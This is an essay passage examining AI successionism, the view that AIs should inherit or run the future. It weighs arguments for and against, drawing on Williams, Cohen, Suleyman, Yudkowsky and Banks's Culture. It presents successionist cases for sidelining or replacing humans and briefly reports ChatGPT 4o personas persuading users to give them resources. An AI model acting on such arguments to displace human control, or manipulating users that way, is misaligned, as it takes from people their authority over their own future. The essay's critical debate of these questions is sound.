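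Experiential successionism is the view that a universe in which only AIs had experiences would have moral worth, and could be better than our world or a more human future. The researcher at the New York party held this view or a stronger one.

A person can hold either view without the other. Someone might want a benevolent AI to run everything for the sake of human experience, and would be appalled if humans disappeared. Someone else might think a galaxy of happy machines would be wonderful, but that humans should decide whether to create it. Safe sidelining gives control successionists almost everything they want, since it leaves humans to decide only local matters. Experiential successionists have no particular reason to object to it, but they would not consider the humans essential.

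Both views can draw on an argument that doesn't mention the history of the universe at all:

1. A mind matters because of what it can experience or achieve.
2. AIs can come to exceed humans in both.
3. It is arbitrary to prefer our own kind merely because it is ours.
4. So we should hand the future over to AIs.

The first premise explains rather well, without referring to species, why we care about a child and not about a thermostat. If an affectionate and witty creature arrived from another planet, few of us would dismiss its pain because its parents weren't human. The third premise draws on the same thought, and on a history in which people gradually stopped treating sex or race as a reason to discount someone's good. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, relied on something like this premise in 2015 when he accused Elon Musk of "speciesism".

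The second premise has two parts. AIs already surpass people at many intellectual tasks, and a superintelligence would by definition go further. Whether AIs can experience anything is much less clear. Minsky dismissed such doubts. He thought that every supposed proof that machines cannot feel tacitly assumes a "magical spark" with no detectable properties, and that if we saw a machine get itself out of difficulties as flexibly as a person does, we would certainly think it was conscious. Perhaps we would, but we might be wrong, and refuting those proofs doesn't show that machines do feel. This matters for Faggella's torch because if our successors turned out to experience nothing, nobody would be left to notice once humans were gone.

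Even if the premises are all true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because being able to experience and achieve more doesn't entitle someone to decide for others. A concert pianist may get far more out of music than her neighbors do, but this gives her no authority over what they listen to. The premises support only the claim that AI minds could matter at least as much as ours, and so perhaps that it would be good for them to exist. To conclude that we should hand over the future, a successionist must also assume that we ought to bring about whatever future contains the most value, however much this harms people alive today, and that AIs in control would produce that future. Many people reject the first assumption, and nobody can yet know whether the second is true.

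Even with both additions, the argument gives successionists strong reasons to let AIs settle other stars, but only a very weak reason to want humans gone. Humans need only one planet in a very large universe. If AIs filled the rest with bliss and discovery, removing humans from Earth would add almost nothing to the total value. The conclusion would change if AIs could have greater claims on Earth's resources than we do, but that would need a separate argument.

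### Does the universe have a preference?

Reading the cosmic story as a record of improvement faces the same objection as Hanson's appeal to natural selection, because the direction of a process doesn't show that we should want it to continue. Bodies age and stars burn out just as reliably, and nobody thinks we should therefore hasten either process.

Successionists can reply that the earlier steps produced things we value, such as eyes and friendship, so we have some reason to expect good things from the next one. This argument is more reasonable because it doesn't deduce values from physics, but the same process also produced parasites and toothache. We are also judging the process as beings who benefited from it, just as the dinosaurs' extinction looks fortunate to us because we are mammals.

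Samuel objects to appealing to the universe's point of view, because value is always value *to someone*, and the universe isn't anyone. Sutton could accept this and reply that conscious AIs would be someone too. But his argument would then depend on comparing what is good for humans with what is good for AIs, and no longer on the universe's point of view.

Verdon's version also leaves it unclear why we need to help bring about futures that turn more free energy into entropy, if the universe overwhelmingly favors them anyway. And the physics includes nothing worth caring about. A wildfire turns free energy into entropy very efficiently. Verdon might say that a fire soon burns itself out, whereas a civilization keeps finding fuel. But a mindless machine that spread from star to star, consuming them all, would do even better, and I doubt that many people at the New York symposium would call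 it a worthy successor.

Schmidhuber's word for the direction is "complexity", which sounds closer to something valuable because brains and cities are complicated. The trouble begins when one tries to define it. On one standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, the complexity of a string of bits *x* is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a fixed computer *U* print it:

*K*(*x*) = min{ |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

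A million zeros have very low complexity, because a short program can print them all. The result of a million coin tosses almost always has very high complexity, because with no pattern to exploit, the program must more or less contain the whole list. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. Nearly all strings are therefore noise, with close to the maximum complexity. The text of *Hamlet* has plenty of patterns, so it is less complex in this sense than static of the same length. If complexity were the measure of value, the best possible universe would be a random one.

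One alternative definition is the physicist Charles Bennett's "logical depth", which measures roughly how long a computer must run to produce a string from its shortest description. Noise scores low, because the program only has to copy it out, and so does a string of a million zeros. Living things, with their long evolutionary history, presumably score high, but so would the result of a very long, pointless calculation. Faggella avoids these problems by using his own term, "potentia", for what he wants to see grow. Nobody can compute an absurd maximum for potentia, but it is also harder to tell whether a given AI has more of it than we do.

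People who welcome succession therefore have to say what they value in minds, as the numbered argument does, because a prediction about the universe can't settle that for them. None of this refutes Schmidhuber's prediction, and his essay never claims that complexity makes things good.

### The plastic forest

Critics of successionism use a parable to show how hard it is to say what one values. A woman is enjoying a walk in a forest when a "forest successionist" offers to replace it with plastic plants and drones, which will have more of whatever she likes. She says she likes real plants, and he asks what she likes about them. She mentions the smell, the insects and the rustling leaves. He promises more of each in artificial form, then scolds her for her backward attachment to the old kind. If she made a mistake, it was letting him treat her list as complete. People find it even harder to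 list what is good about love or happiness. If an AI maximized every item we managed to write down, it might well displace the things we forgot.

Successionists can reply that a plastic forest is worse, but that someone who wanted to improve on forests would try harder. A better forest might have trees the size of redwoods, with natural handholds for climbing and walkways between them. It would have fireflies and glowing mushrooms to light the night, no ticks, and bears that never attacked anyone. The woman's present forest isn't the original one, either. Loggers have cut down nearly all of the old forest in the eastern United States, and a fungus has made the American chestnut, once one of its most important trees, functionally extinct. If she would welcome a drastic change that brought the old forest back, she can't object to drastic change as such.

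I find this reply convincing about forests. It shows that being unable to define what we love is not a reason to reject every replacement, and a successor with humor and affection is at least as conceivable as a forest without ticks. But a better forest is better for the people who walk in it, and they are still there to object if they dislike the changes. In experiential succession, the people are replaced too. Replacing the trees also wrongs nobody, because trees, unlike people, have no plans for the future.

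A gentler picture of succession escapes part of this objection. Fifty years from now, someone may have long known an AI that is compassionate and funny, and may decide to leave her place in the world to it instead of having children. Nobody forced her, and she is relying on ordinary affection rather than a theory of value. She may have misjudged the AI, but the choice is hers to make, which is different from making it for everyone else's children too.

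### Why the view appeals

Kulveit focuses on why successionism might spread rather than whether it is true. He starts with people who work on AI. Most of them know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and nearly all of them want to think of themselves as good, which is hard to reconcile with those arguments. Becoming obsolete is sad to imagine, extinction is frightening, and nobody likes expecting to be on the wrong side of history. The warnings also clash with a couple of centuries of experience that technical progress usually makes life better. Kulveit thinks ideas that relieve this discomfort have an advantage. Successionism relieves nearly all of it, because AI builders who accept it can believe that the future will be good and that they are its heroes. It draws on ideas that were already common, including contempt for human failings, the struggle against prejudice, and the thought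 that AIs are our children.

A commenter on Kulveit's post complained that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Both complaints seem fair. A belief can be both comforting and true, as when a patient is relieved to hear that a lump is benign. Kulveit does think successionism is false and dangerous, but his psychological explanation isn't his reason for thinking so, and he puts his counterarguments in an appendix.

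The explanation does affect how much weight to give the view's popularity. If people who build AI would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the applause in New York is weak evidence for it. But the explanation fits some successionists better than others. Moravec published his version in 1988 and Minsky published his in 1994, when machines posed no immediate danger and people building AI had much less guilt to relieve.

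In his appendix, Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might someday be desirable, then acting as if they had established the much bolder claim that the succession we are likely to get will be good. Faggella is less open to this charge than Verdon because he would welcome only a worthy successor. Kulveit also says that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. Moravec would answer that the machines are those children, but parents who want their children to inherit the future do not usually mean machines that somebody else built.

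That leaves persuasion, which would meet Sutton's condition that the change be voluntary. Kulveit is wary of it because an AI can get better at persuading people without understanding morality any better. He points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, a model few people would want in charge of the world, had already persuaded users to give them resources and argue for AI rights. If humanity voted for succession after years of conversation with much more persuasive systems, we would need evidence besides the vote that those systems deserved to succeed us.

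## The case for keeping humanity at the center

Successionists usually compare what humans and AIs could offer, and expect the AIs to win. People who want to keep humanity at the center can dispute that comparison, but several have argued that it wouldn't settle the matter even if the AIs did win. They appeal to loyalty, the value of what already exists, human dignity, or people's authority over their own lives. These arguments defend different roles for humanity, so someone can accept one and reject the rest.

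### Which side are you on?

In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), the English philosopher Bernard Williams distinguishes the claim that humans are important on a scale the universe itself provides from the claim that humans are important to us. He thinks the idea of a cosmic scale is left over from a time when people believed that God watched them with special concern. Someone who says humans are vanishingly small in the scheme of things still believes in that scale and puts us near the bottom, but if there is no such scale, humans can't rank low on it.

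Humans can still matter to one another. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. Williams thinks "they're human" is reason enough to help, and that we can act on it without supposing that humans have any cosmic importance.

He tests this reason by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking. They run peaceful societies much more successfully than humans do, and they have found that too much cultural autonomy is destructive. So they propose to manage us and painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to the species, and everyone would understand them because we already have that loyalty. We rarely need to mention it because no other animal on Earth can appeal to loyalty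 to its own species.

Williams then challenges the collaborators, who accept alien management on principles they share with the aliens. Suppose the aliens concluded, after long study of our history, that things here would never improve until humans were gone. The collaborators might not agree, but they couldn't rule out that their reluctance was one more selfish prejudice. He thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

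The collaborators have a better answer than he allows. Principles that humans and benevolent aliens could share would very likely forbid killing peaceful beings, so a collaborator can accept good government and refuse extermination without mentioning species. The question has more force when the aliens offer only to govern. Someone may admit that the aliens would govern better and still not want them to, much as people in a colony can want independence from a competent empire.

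That offer resembles safe sidelining, except that the aliens also plan to change what people are like. Loyalty is a direct argument for the extra moral weight that humans give one another. It is an argument for humans continuing to steer only if governing ourselves is part of what we want for humans, which it probably is for most people.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism, compares loyalty to humanity with loyalty to one's family. A father doesn't have to think his daughter is the best violinist in the city, and he wouldn't exchange her for the girl who is. The comparison explains how a preference can be reasonable without resting on a ranking, but it's less clear how well it applies to humanity as a whole. Families share homes and memories, while strangers in Lima and Oslo may share little beyond being human. People do send money to earthquake victims they will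 never meet, so the wider loyalty is real, if weaker. But some people feel no more attached to the humans of ten thousand years from now than to the AIs of that time. Williams gives them little reason to feel otherwise, because he describes a loyalty that most people have and doesn't prove that everyone should have it.

### Keeping what already exists

Another argument may persuade people who lack this loyalty, since it applies to cathedrals and languages as much as to humans. In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, not only for how much value it contains. They can also value it for its special relation to them, as a widower values his wife's old coat. Cohen adds briefly that we should accept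 some things as given and not try to shape everything.

Ralf Bader (2013), reviewing Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing gets for being the one we have. We should replace it only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose a town hall is worth 10 and the bias toward keeping it adds 3. A new hall worth 12 would be better, but it would have to be worth more than 13 to justify demolishing the old one. The bias can therefore be outweighed, and successionists who expect AIs to contain vastly more value than humans will say that it easily is. They would still have to explain why the AIs couldn't exist somewhere else without replacing humans.

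Bader finds a stranger problem. If the town wrongly builds the hall worth 12, that hall also gains extra weight because it now exists. If the extra weight is again 3, the new hall counts for 15 and the old one counted for 13, so the people who were right to oppose the change should be glad of it afterward. It would even be wrong to correct the mistake by building the hall worth 14. Similarly, a mediocre AI successor that should never have replaced us would have a claim to stay once it had.

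The bias also covers things that will exist in the future whatever we do. Bader infers that if a replacement is bound to happen, and the old thing and the new one have equal extra weight, we have no reason of this kind to regret it. If Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, even a conservative of Cohen's sort might have nothing to mourn. This is hard to believe, which counts against the theory more than against the regret. Bader also says it is unclear whether the theory would give us a reason to at least delay the replacement. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, a review of a book about people who welcome human extinction, answers fatalism more simply by noting that every individual dies, and nobody thinks this justifies homicide.

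Other philosophers have looked for a better basis for the same intuition. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the idea that we become attached to the things that make up our lives, and that severing an attachment hurts. Nearly everyone is attached to some humans, so this reason is easy to accept, but it would no longer apply if people stopped minding the loss, which a persuasive enough AI might bring about. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems with explanations based on a thing's mere existence or on people's attitudes to it. He prefers one based on how the thing itself is affected, which would presumably apply even if nobody minded the loss.

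Humanity as a whole may also be worth conserving. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity continues, many of them horribly and too early. Their deaths alone therefore can't explain everything that seems terrible about extinction. The main difference is that others survive them if humanity continues.

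Johann Frick's *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to last. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response. If we should maximize happy lives, happy AIs might serve as well as happy humans if they succeeded us, and a data center might hold more of them than a planet could hold humans. If humanity has final value, AIs are no substitute for it, just as a thousand newly invented languages wouldn't make up for the loss of Greek.

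*‘Humanity’*, a paper that examines Frick's argument, points out that he leaves open what has to survive, and that few people think humanity is simply all the humans now alive. If humanity is a biological species, it survives safe sidelining unharmed. If it is more like a shared enterprise, with its own sciences and politics, it might not survive having everything important done for it. Frick's argument supports keeping humans in existence on either reading, but supports keeping them in charge only on the second.

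### Worth that doesn't depend on ability

Bader thinks Cohen should not have tried to protect existing things by giving them extra value. He finds it more promising to say that they have a status others must respect. For people, at least, this is an old idea, and the status is usually called dignity.

*Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, warns that treating the two as nearly equivalent encourages us to value people for the work they can do. It says a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God. An unconscious patient therefore has as much worth as a surgeon. On this account, a machine cannot reduce human worth by being more intelligent than we are, because that worth does not depend on intelligence.

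Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, who wrote about workers during the first great industrial revolution. Leo XIV thought AI posed new challenges for human dignity, justice and labor. His predecessor, Francis, had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that we would condemn humanity to a future without hope if we took away people's ability to decide about their own lives and left them dependent on the choices of machines. Appeals to dignity are primarily about people's moral weight, but Francis evidently thought that respecting people includes letting them run their lives.

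Someone who doesn't believe in God can accept most of this. Hospitals already apply a similar principle when they protect a patient with severe dementia by the same rules as a professor. If people have this status, it is wrong to remove them just to make room for something more valuable, however much more valuable it is. This makes dignity a firmer barrier to forced replacement than Cohen's bias, which a large enough gain can outweigh.

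But the secular version gives no obvious reason to limit dignity to humans. If a person has dignity because she has a life of her own that can go well or badly, an AI with such a life would have dignity too. Humans would keep their full moral weight, but they would no longer be the only ones with moral weight, and they might not have the most.

### The authority to say no

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants humans to keep control however capable AI becomes. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he announced a team to build AI with limited autonomy, mostly specialized in fields such as medicine and energy, and always in the service of people. He writes that "humans matter more than AI" and that humanity should remain "at the top of the food chain". In a Project Syndicate article, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he says AI must "forever remain unequivocally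 subordinate to humanity". In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) reports that the company will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission".

This plan is meant mainly to keep humans steering, but also to keep them needed, since Suleyman promises AI that will "support and grow human roles". Humans would find it harder to keep their rank as the most capable. By Suleyman's account, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from a medical journal, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. A collection of such systems, one for each field, could outperform humans in all of them even if no single system was a superintelligence. Doctors might then keep the final word on diagnoses that they were much worse at making, but a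 doctor who is usually wrong when she disagrees with the system has little reason to overrule it.

Suleyman also concedes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how we could contain or align a system built to keep getting smarter. Every laboratory and government would have to do so forever, while developers of less cautious systems might move faster. He hopes that specialized systems will be easier to control, but even if they are, we would still need a way to deal with systems that keep getting smarter.

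He says more about how humans might stay in charge than about why they should. Some critics of successionism have justified human control by arguing that people are entitled to defend their place in the world without proving that it is the best possible arrangement. Similarly, a family doesn't need a theory of value to refuse to give its house to cleverer neighbors who would make better use of it.

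One objection is that everyone else can make the same claim. The founder of an AI company could defend her project without proving that it will benefit anyone, and an AI could claim all the stars it can reach just because it wants them. The example of the house suggests a limit, because owning a house doesn't entitle the family to take over the street or to dig a pond that floods the cellar next door. Similarly, the founder can't appeal to her own independence if her product would end everyone else's. This argument alone also doesn't give humans the right to decide what happens in galaxies where nobody lives.

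So the argument supports human control on Earth and leaves control of the wider universe open. This falls well short of what Suleyman wants, but it still counts against safe sidelining, in which people elect their mayors only because the AI allows it. A family that could stay in its house only as long as the neighbors felt generous would be right to want something more secure, even if the neighbors had always been generous.

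### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism at a party in California's Napa Valley, during an argument that the physicist Max Tegmark witnessed and describes in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free. Musk asked why he was so confident that they wouldn't destroy everything we care about. Page replied that Musk was treating some forms of life as inferior merely because they were made of silicon. That may have been true of Musk, but it didn't answer his question, because people can want protection from minds that might harm them without being prejudiced against silicon.

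The charge of speciesism has more force against people who would favor humans even if AIs were harmless. It comes from the debate about animals, where the philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term in *Animal Liberation* (1975). He argued that speciesists give more weight to the interests of their own species without good reason, as racists do for their own race, and that a given amount of pain is equally bad whoever feels it.

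Williams replies that preferring humans doesn't work in the same way as racism. When racists had to justify themselves, few of them thought it enough to say that someone was black. They made false claims about intelligence or character, which served to keep the racist system going. People who rescue other humans from a fire don't rely on any such theory. He also points out that oppressed humans can speak for themselves and demand a justification, whereas other animals never will.

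This reply explains the history better than it answers the charge. A racist could give up the false science and say he simply prefers his own kind. His preference would then have the form Williams describes, but we would object to it as much as before because of how it leads him to treat everyone else. So we probably have to judge loyalty to humans the same way, by how it leads people to treat outsiders.

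The philosopher Julian Savulescu has criticized Williams on similar grounds. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau (2016) defends Williams against both Savulescu and Singer, and lists several of Savulescu's objections. Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also accuses Williams of relying on internalism, the disputed theory that a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about.

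The complaint about arbitrariness is the easiest to answer. People don't choose or earn their species, but they don't choose their parents either, and few people conclude that they owe their parents nothing. The complaint about internalism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what they care about, is harder to answer. On this view, loyalty to humanity gives reasons to loyal people, but a committed successionist has no reason to join them, and a contented racist may have no reason to change. Anyone who wants to say that the racist is wrong needs a standard outside their own loyalties, and may then have to judge loyalty to humans by the same standard.

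Williams distrusts such standards. Singer and other utilitarians sometimes appeal to an ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows of all suffering and minds it all equally. Williams thinks that taking on that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and that anyone who let it guide them would annihilate the planet if they could. But the observer would want to annihilate the planet only if it gave no weight to anything good. One who also took on the joy of every wedding and every swim in the sea might well spare us. Williams is more convincing when he says that no one could stay sane while caring equally about all the world's pain, and that concern for animals grows out of human sympathy and doesn't require us to leave it behind.

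### If humans are no longer the most capable

Many people defend humanity's special standing by pointing to what humans can do. Williams quotes Singer's view that killing a person is more serious than killing other animals because of our superior mental powers, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy. If having more of these powers gave a being higher standing, a superintelligence that had more of them than we do could outrank us.

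The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar worry, arguing that if being smarter entitles us to eat animals, it would also entitle aliens to eat us, provided they were as far above us as we are above cows. Williams answers that a meat-eater may care about how much an animal understands, not how far behind us it is. By that standard, aliens would not be entitled to eat people, because people understand enough, however much more the aliens understand. This argument protects humans but not their special position, because any AI that also understood enough would have the same protection.

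Loyalty, existing value, dignity and the authority to refuse don't depend on being the most capable, so each would still apply if AI surpassed us. However, they would not all be equally likely to persuade an AI powerful enough to decide whether humanity kept its central role. Loyalty to humanity gives humans a reason to put humanity first. If AIs came to feel loyalty to their own kind, Williams's account would support them just as well, and it would give them no reason to put us first. An AI could share the other reasons. It might respect human dignity for the same reasons we do, or leave people in charge of their own planet because it wanted its own affairs left alone. Something like Cohen's conservatism might lead it to preserve us, as a city preserves a medieval church it would never build today. But even if these arguments are good, whether an AI acted on them would depend on what it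 cared about.

### May humans rule over AIs that matter?

Keeping an AI subordinate raises no question of fairness if it experiences nothing and has no interests of its own. Suleyman hopes AI will remain like this, and in an August 2025 essay he argued that companies should build AI for people, not AI that seems to be a person. But an AI might come to have moral status even if nobody intended it, and its interests would then count for their own sake.

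The comparison with family supports human control less than it seems to. A mother may spend her savings on her own children's education and nothing on the children next door, but she has no right to make those children clean her house. Loyalty can justify helping our own side more, and perhaps saving them first from a fire, but it doesn't justify ruling others for our benefit.

Williams would not help the rulers either. He thinks the only moral question about other animals is how we should treat them, because they can't argue back. If intelligent aliens arrived, someone who took the same view of them would have "seriously underestimated the problem", ethically and probably practically. We would have to work out terms with them. If we were too different to live together, he suggests, the best we could do might be a non-aggression pact and keeping our distance.

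Danger can justify control even when loyalty can't. A government may quarantine a traveler with a deadly infection even though he has done nothing wrong, and humans might likewise restrict an AI until they can tell whether it is safe. But quarantine ends when the danger does, and nobody may put the traveler to work for profit in the meantime. Danger could justify Suleyman's "forever" only if the danger never passed.

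Loyalty does give humans a good reason not to create such AIs, since that decision can't wrong AIs that don't exist yet. A couple may decide against a fourth child because the three they have need all their attention. But if they have the fourth anyway, it would be wrong to raise that child as a servant to the others.

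## The case for letting humans grow before greater minds are made

In *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay he posted in December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that humans should first grow much more intelligent themselves and then decide whether to create minds greater than ours. In his view, waiting keeps the choice open, just as a couple who decide against a fourth child this year can still have one in five years. His argument concerns what could still be wrong if the superintelligences were kind and everyone was well, whereas *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later co-wrote, argues from danger.

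### The Culture and the extra lion

His example is the Culture, a civilization in novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) describes about thirty trillion people, living mostly on enormous ring-shaped habitats in space. They live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and have glands that release mood-altering drugs on command. They have no laws. Neighbors stop inviting a rude person to parties, and a drone follows a murderer for life to prevent another killing. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run the ships and the larger habitats. A starship doesn't need the humans aboard, whose status Banks describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

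Yudkowsky finds several faults with this life. The games are complicated but have no lasting consequences, and people who want something ask a Mind for it instead of working out how to get it. He also finds it strange that people who live for four hundred years never grow into Minds themselves. But he thinks the main fault is the presence of the Minds, and he explains why using C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help the talking lion Aslan defeat a witch who has imposed an endless winter on Narnia. Aslan musters the army and beats the witch, so it's hard to see why he needs the children. Yudkowsky complains that the story has "an extra lion", since the children could have led the army without Aslan.

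Yudkowsky objects to the Minds taking the central role from people, and says he doesn't mean their habit of using people as pawns, which a better Culture could forbid. He asks readers to imagine the same technology, health, wealth and freedom "without any Minds around to usurp the role of main character", and plainly expects them to prefer it. In at least one of the novels, *Excession*, the protagonists are literally machines, as Fetlińska observes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*.

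Some readers had no such preference. One commenter wrote that he would never be the main character anyway, so he didn't care who was, as long as the story continued. Most people don't have a leading part in human history, but a nurse who will never appear in a history book may still have one on her ward, and in the Culture a Mind could take that over too. Yudkowsky wants to keep superintelligences off people's "local playing field" so that people have a future that depends on what they do. He isn't trying to protect humanity's rank in the universe, which he believes is so large that far greater minds than ours already exist somewhere, and this doesn't trouble him.

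The comparison with Narnia is weaker for the creatures the witch has turned to stone. They would presumably want the lion to come at once, whatever that did to the children's roles in the story. Yudkowsky can agree, because he thinks we should rescue people who need it as fast as possible and then be done. He asks his question about a world where everyone is already healthy and rich, so it applies only after the rescue.

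### A superintelligence that isn't a person

An obvious objection is that removing the Minds would also remove the wealth they produce. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who says this has admitted that the Minds are a drawback, accepted for the sake of the wealth. He hopes to avoid that drawback by making the first superintelligence one that isn't sentient, meaning that it has no experiences and isn't a person. It could do a Mind's work without being someone who overshadows humans. Humans would then grow in intelligence at a pace that suits a good life, and eventually decide for themselves "what sort of galaxy to create, and how to people it".

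So he doesn't object to greater minds as such. New people might one day start life as Minds, or with a temperament that isn't troubled by having Minds for neighbors. He wants to protect people who already exist, with the feelings they already have. He imagines a critic who says that six billion living people are very few compared with everyone who might ever live. He answers that the future should begin with concern for the living because he wants it to continue that way.

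Yudkowsky gave another reason a day earlier in *Can't Unbirth a Child*. Suppose we made a sentient AI, and it was lonely and created trillions of others, each a different person. They are peaceful, pay for their living space and care about one another, but they also very strongly want to make giant cheesecakes. Then they ask for the vote. If we refuse, we become an aristocracy ruling over people who matter no less than we do. If we agree, nearly all the galaxy becomes cheesecake. Yudkowsky sees no good way out, so he advises against creating such beings, since we could make a nonsentient AI sentient later but can't unmake a person. Even a single sentient superintelligence might matter more, morally, than our whole species.

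This is a stronger argument than the one about the lion, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about living beside greater minds. But it requires us to know that the machine isn't sentient. Yudkowsky admitted he was somewhat confused about this, though he thought it was probably easier to build a powerful AI without experiences than to find a test that shows which computations are definitely not people. We may need the test as well, because an AI that modeled people in enough detail might create people inside itself. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Nonsentient Optimizers* describes the worry as conscious minds trapped helplessly inside the machine. No accepted test exists today, so a company that wanted to follow his advice couldn't be sure it had.

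Another commenter warned that such high standards would let someone with lower standards build a superintelligence first. Suleyman's plan has the same weakness. This is a reason for developers to agree on a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong.

Another complaint was that Yudkowsky only states his own intuitions, which the rest of humanity may not share. He replied by asking what other kind of argument anyone could give for why something isn't fun. That is a fair reply about his own preferences, but if the case rests on what people would prefer, he can't know in advance that they will agree with him. Leaving the decision to humans means accepting that they may choose the Minds.

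### The person who grows fastest

Humans might also sideline one another. A commenter called Zubon pointed out that among six billion people, someone's idea of a suitable pace of growth will be "really really fast". That person would reach the level of a Mind long before the rest, who would then be no better off than the children in Narnia. Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could fence off people who grow too fast, or slow their experience of time.

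Suppose that people's minds run as software and that we can measure intelligence well enough to say when it has doubled. Ana wants to double hers every ten years, and her equally intelligent brother Ben wants to double his every year. After ten years, she would be twice as intelligent as before, and he would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as intelligent. The superintelligence could keep them level by running Ben's mind at a tenth of normal speed. Those ten years would then feel like one year to him, so he would double his intelligence only once, and both would still experience growth at the pace they want.

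But Ben has missed most of a decade of his sister's life, and when they talk, she seems to him to speak ten times too fast. A later commenter objected that people care a lot about how fast they run, and that society would split into groups that could hardly mix. Zubon also found it an odd moral stance to restrict one person's intelligence because others aren't ready for anyone that smart.

Yudkowsky reasonably answers that if anyone may grow as fast as they can, everyone else may have to grow faster than they would like to keep up. Athletes face the same problem with drugs, and many who would take them to match their rivals are glad of a rule that bans them for everyone. A rule limiting how fast people grow would still leave some people ahead of others, but people already live with that. It would only have to prevent a gap so wide that nobody else's efforts made any difference.

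### Does it help if nobody is at home?

Whoever enforces these boundaries and speed limits has to be extremely powerful. A superintelligence that decided how fast Ben could think would have more control over him than the Minds usually have over anyone in the Culture, whether or not it felt anything.

A superintelligence could also outdo humans at everything. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay from November 2025, imagines a machine that paints, composes, plans wars and governs better than anyone in history. Even if it were benevolent and generous, people would be left "wallowing in our own inferiority". The essay suggests that the elaborate games they invented with its help would mostly distract them from having no destiny outside its care. None of this requires the machine to be sentient.

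Nonsentience might still make the loss of rank easier to bear. Weightlifters don't resent cranes for lifting far more than they can, perhaps because a crane isn't someone they can lose to. But an operator controls the crane, whereas Yudkowsky's superintelligence would make some decisions itself. Whether people kept control would depend on how it behaved.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a beneficial superintelligence that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like the laws of nature, and vanish once nobody needed it. The laws of nature limit everyone, but people can learn them and plan around them. *Free to Optimize* argues that a world with meddling gods smarter than humans is less predictable for the people living in it. A superintelligence that acted as a fixed law of nature would therefore sideline people much less than one that governed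 them.

The difficulty is that a superintelligence, unlike gravity, would have to decide whether to help. Suppose an epidemic breaks out, and the superintelligence could cure it in an afternoon while human doctors would need two years. If it stands back, many people die for the sake of human independence, and if it steps in at every such moment, it will soon be running the hospitals. Yudkowsky's distinction between rescue and taking over is sensible, but it works best when the rescue has an end, and new emergencies will keep arising. He could try to put the protection into the rules, for example by making dangerous infections impossible. People would still be free to run the hospitals, but they would have less work to do there.

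### In defense of the Minds

Perhaps people would be better off without the control that Yudkowsky wants to preserve. In a comment on his essay, one defender of the Culture argued that people seeking glory through war have caused human civilizations to collapse, and that someone will always be ready to overturn an arrangement that benefits everybody. On this view, humans need something like the Minds to protect them from one another. Banks had similar doubts about humans, writing that the Culture's fundamental rationality may put it beyond our species' reach and that our history is "arguably, not encouraging".

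In his notes, Banks also defends how the Culture distributes power. Anyone may propose a vote on anything, and every human or machine the result would affect may take part. People can have more power the less they want it, and the Culture diverts most megalomaniacs into complicated games. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so nobody exploits anyone. Nothing is compulsory, and anyone who dislikes the Culture can leave. Banks grants that people hate to feel useless, and he lets them take pride in the Culture's good works among less advanced civilizations. Yudkowsky thinks this "isn't going to cut it", since the Minds could do those good works better and faster.

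The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale, and also says that the Minds govern the worlds where its people live. Both descriptions seem right. The Culture's citizens can vote, which gives them more say than the children have under Aslan in Narnia. But a supervising machine usually carries out what the citizens vote for, and humans serve mostly as liaison officers. Banks says that even the most arrogant starships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. If a ship is only pretending, its guests have little to rely on besides its good manners.

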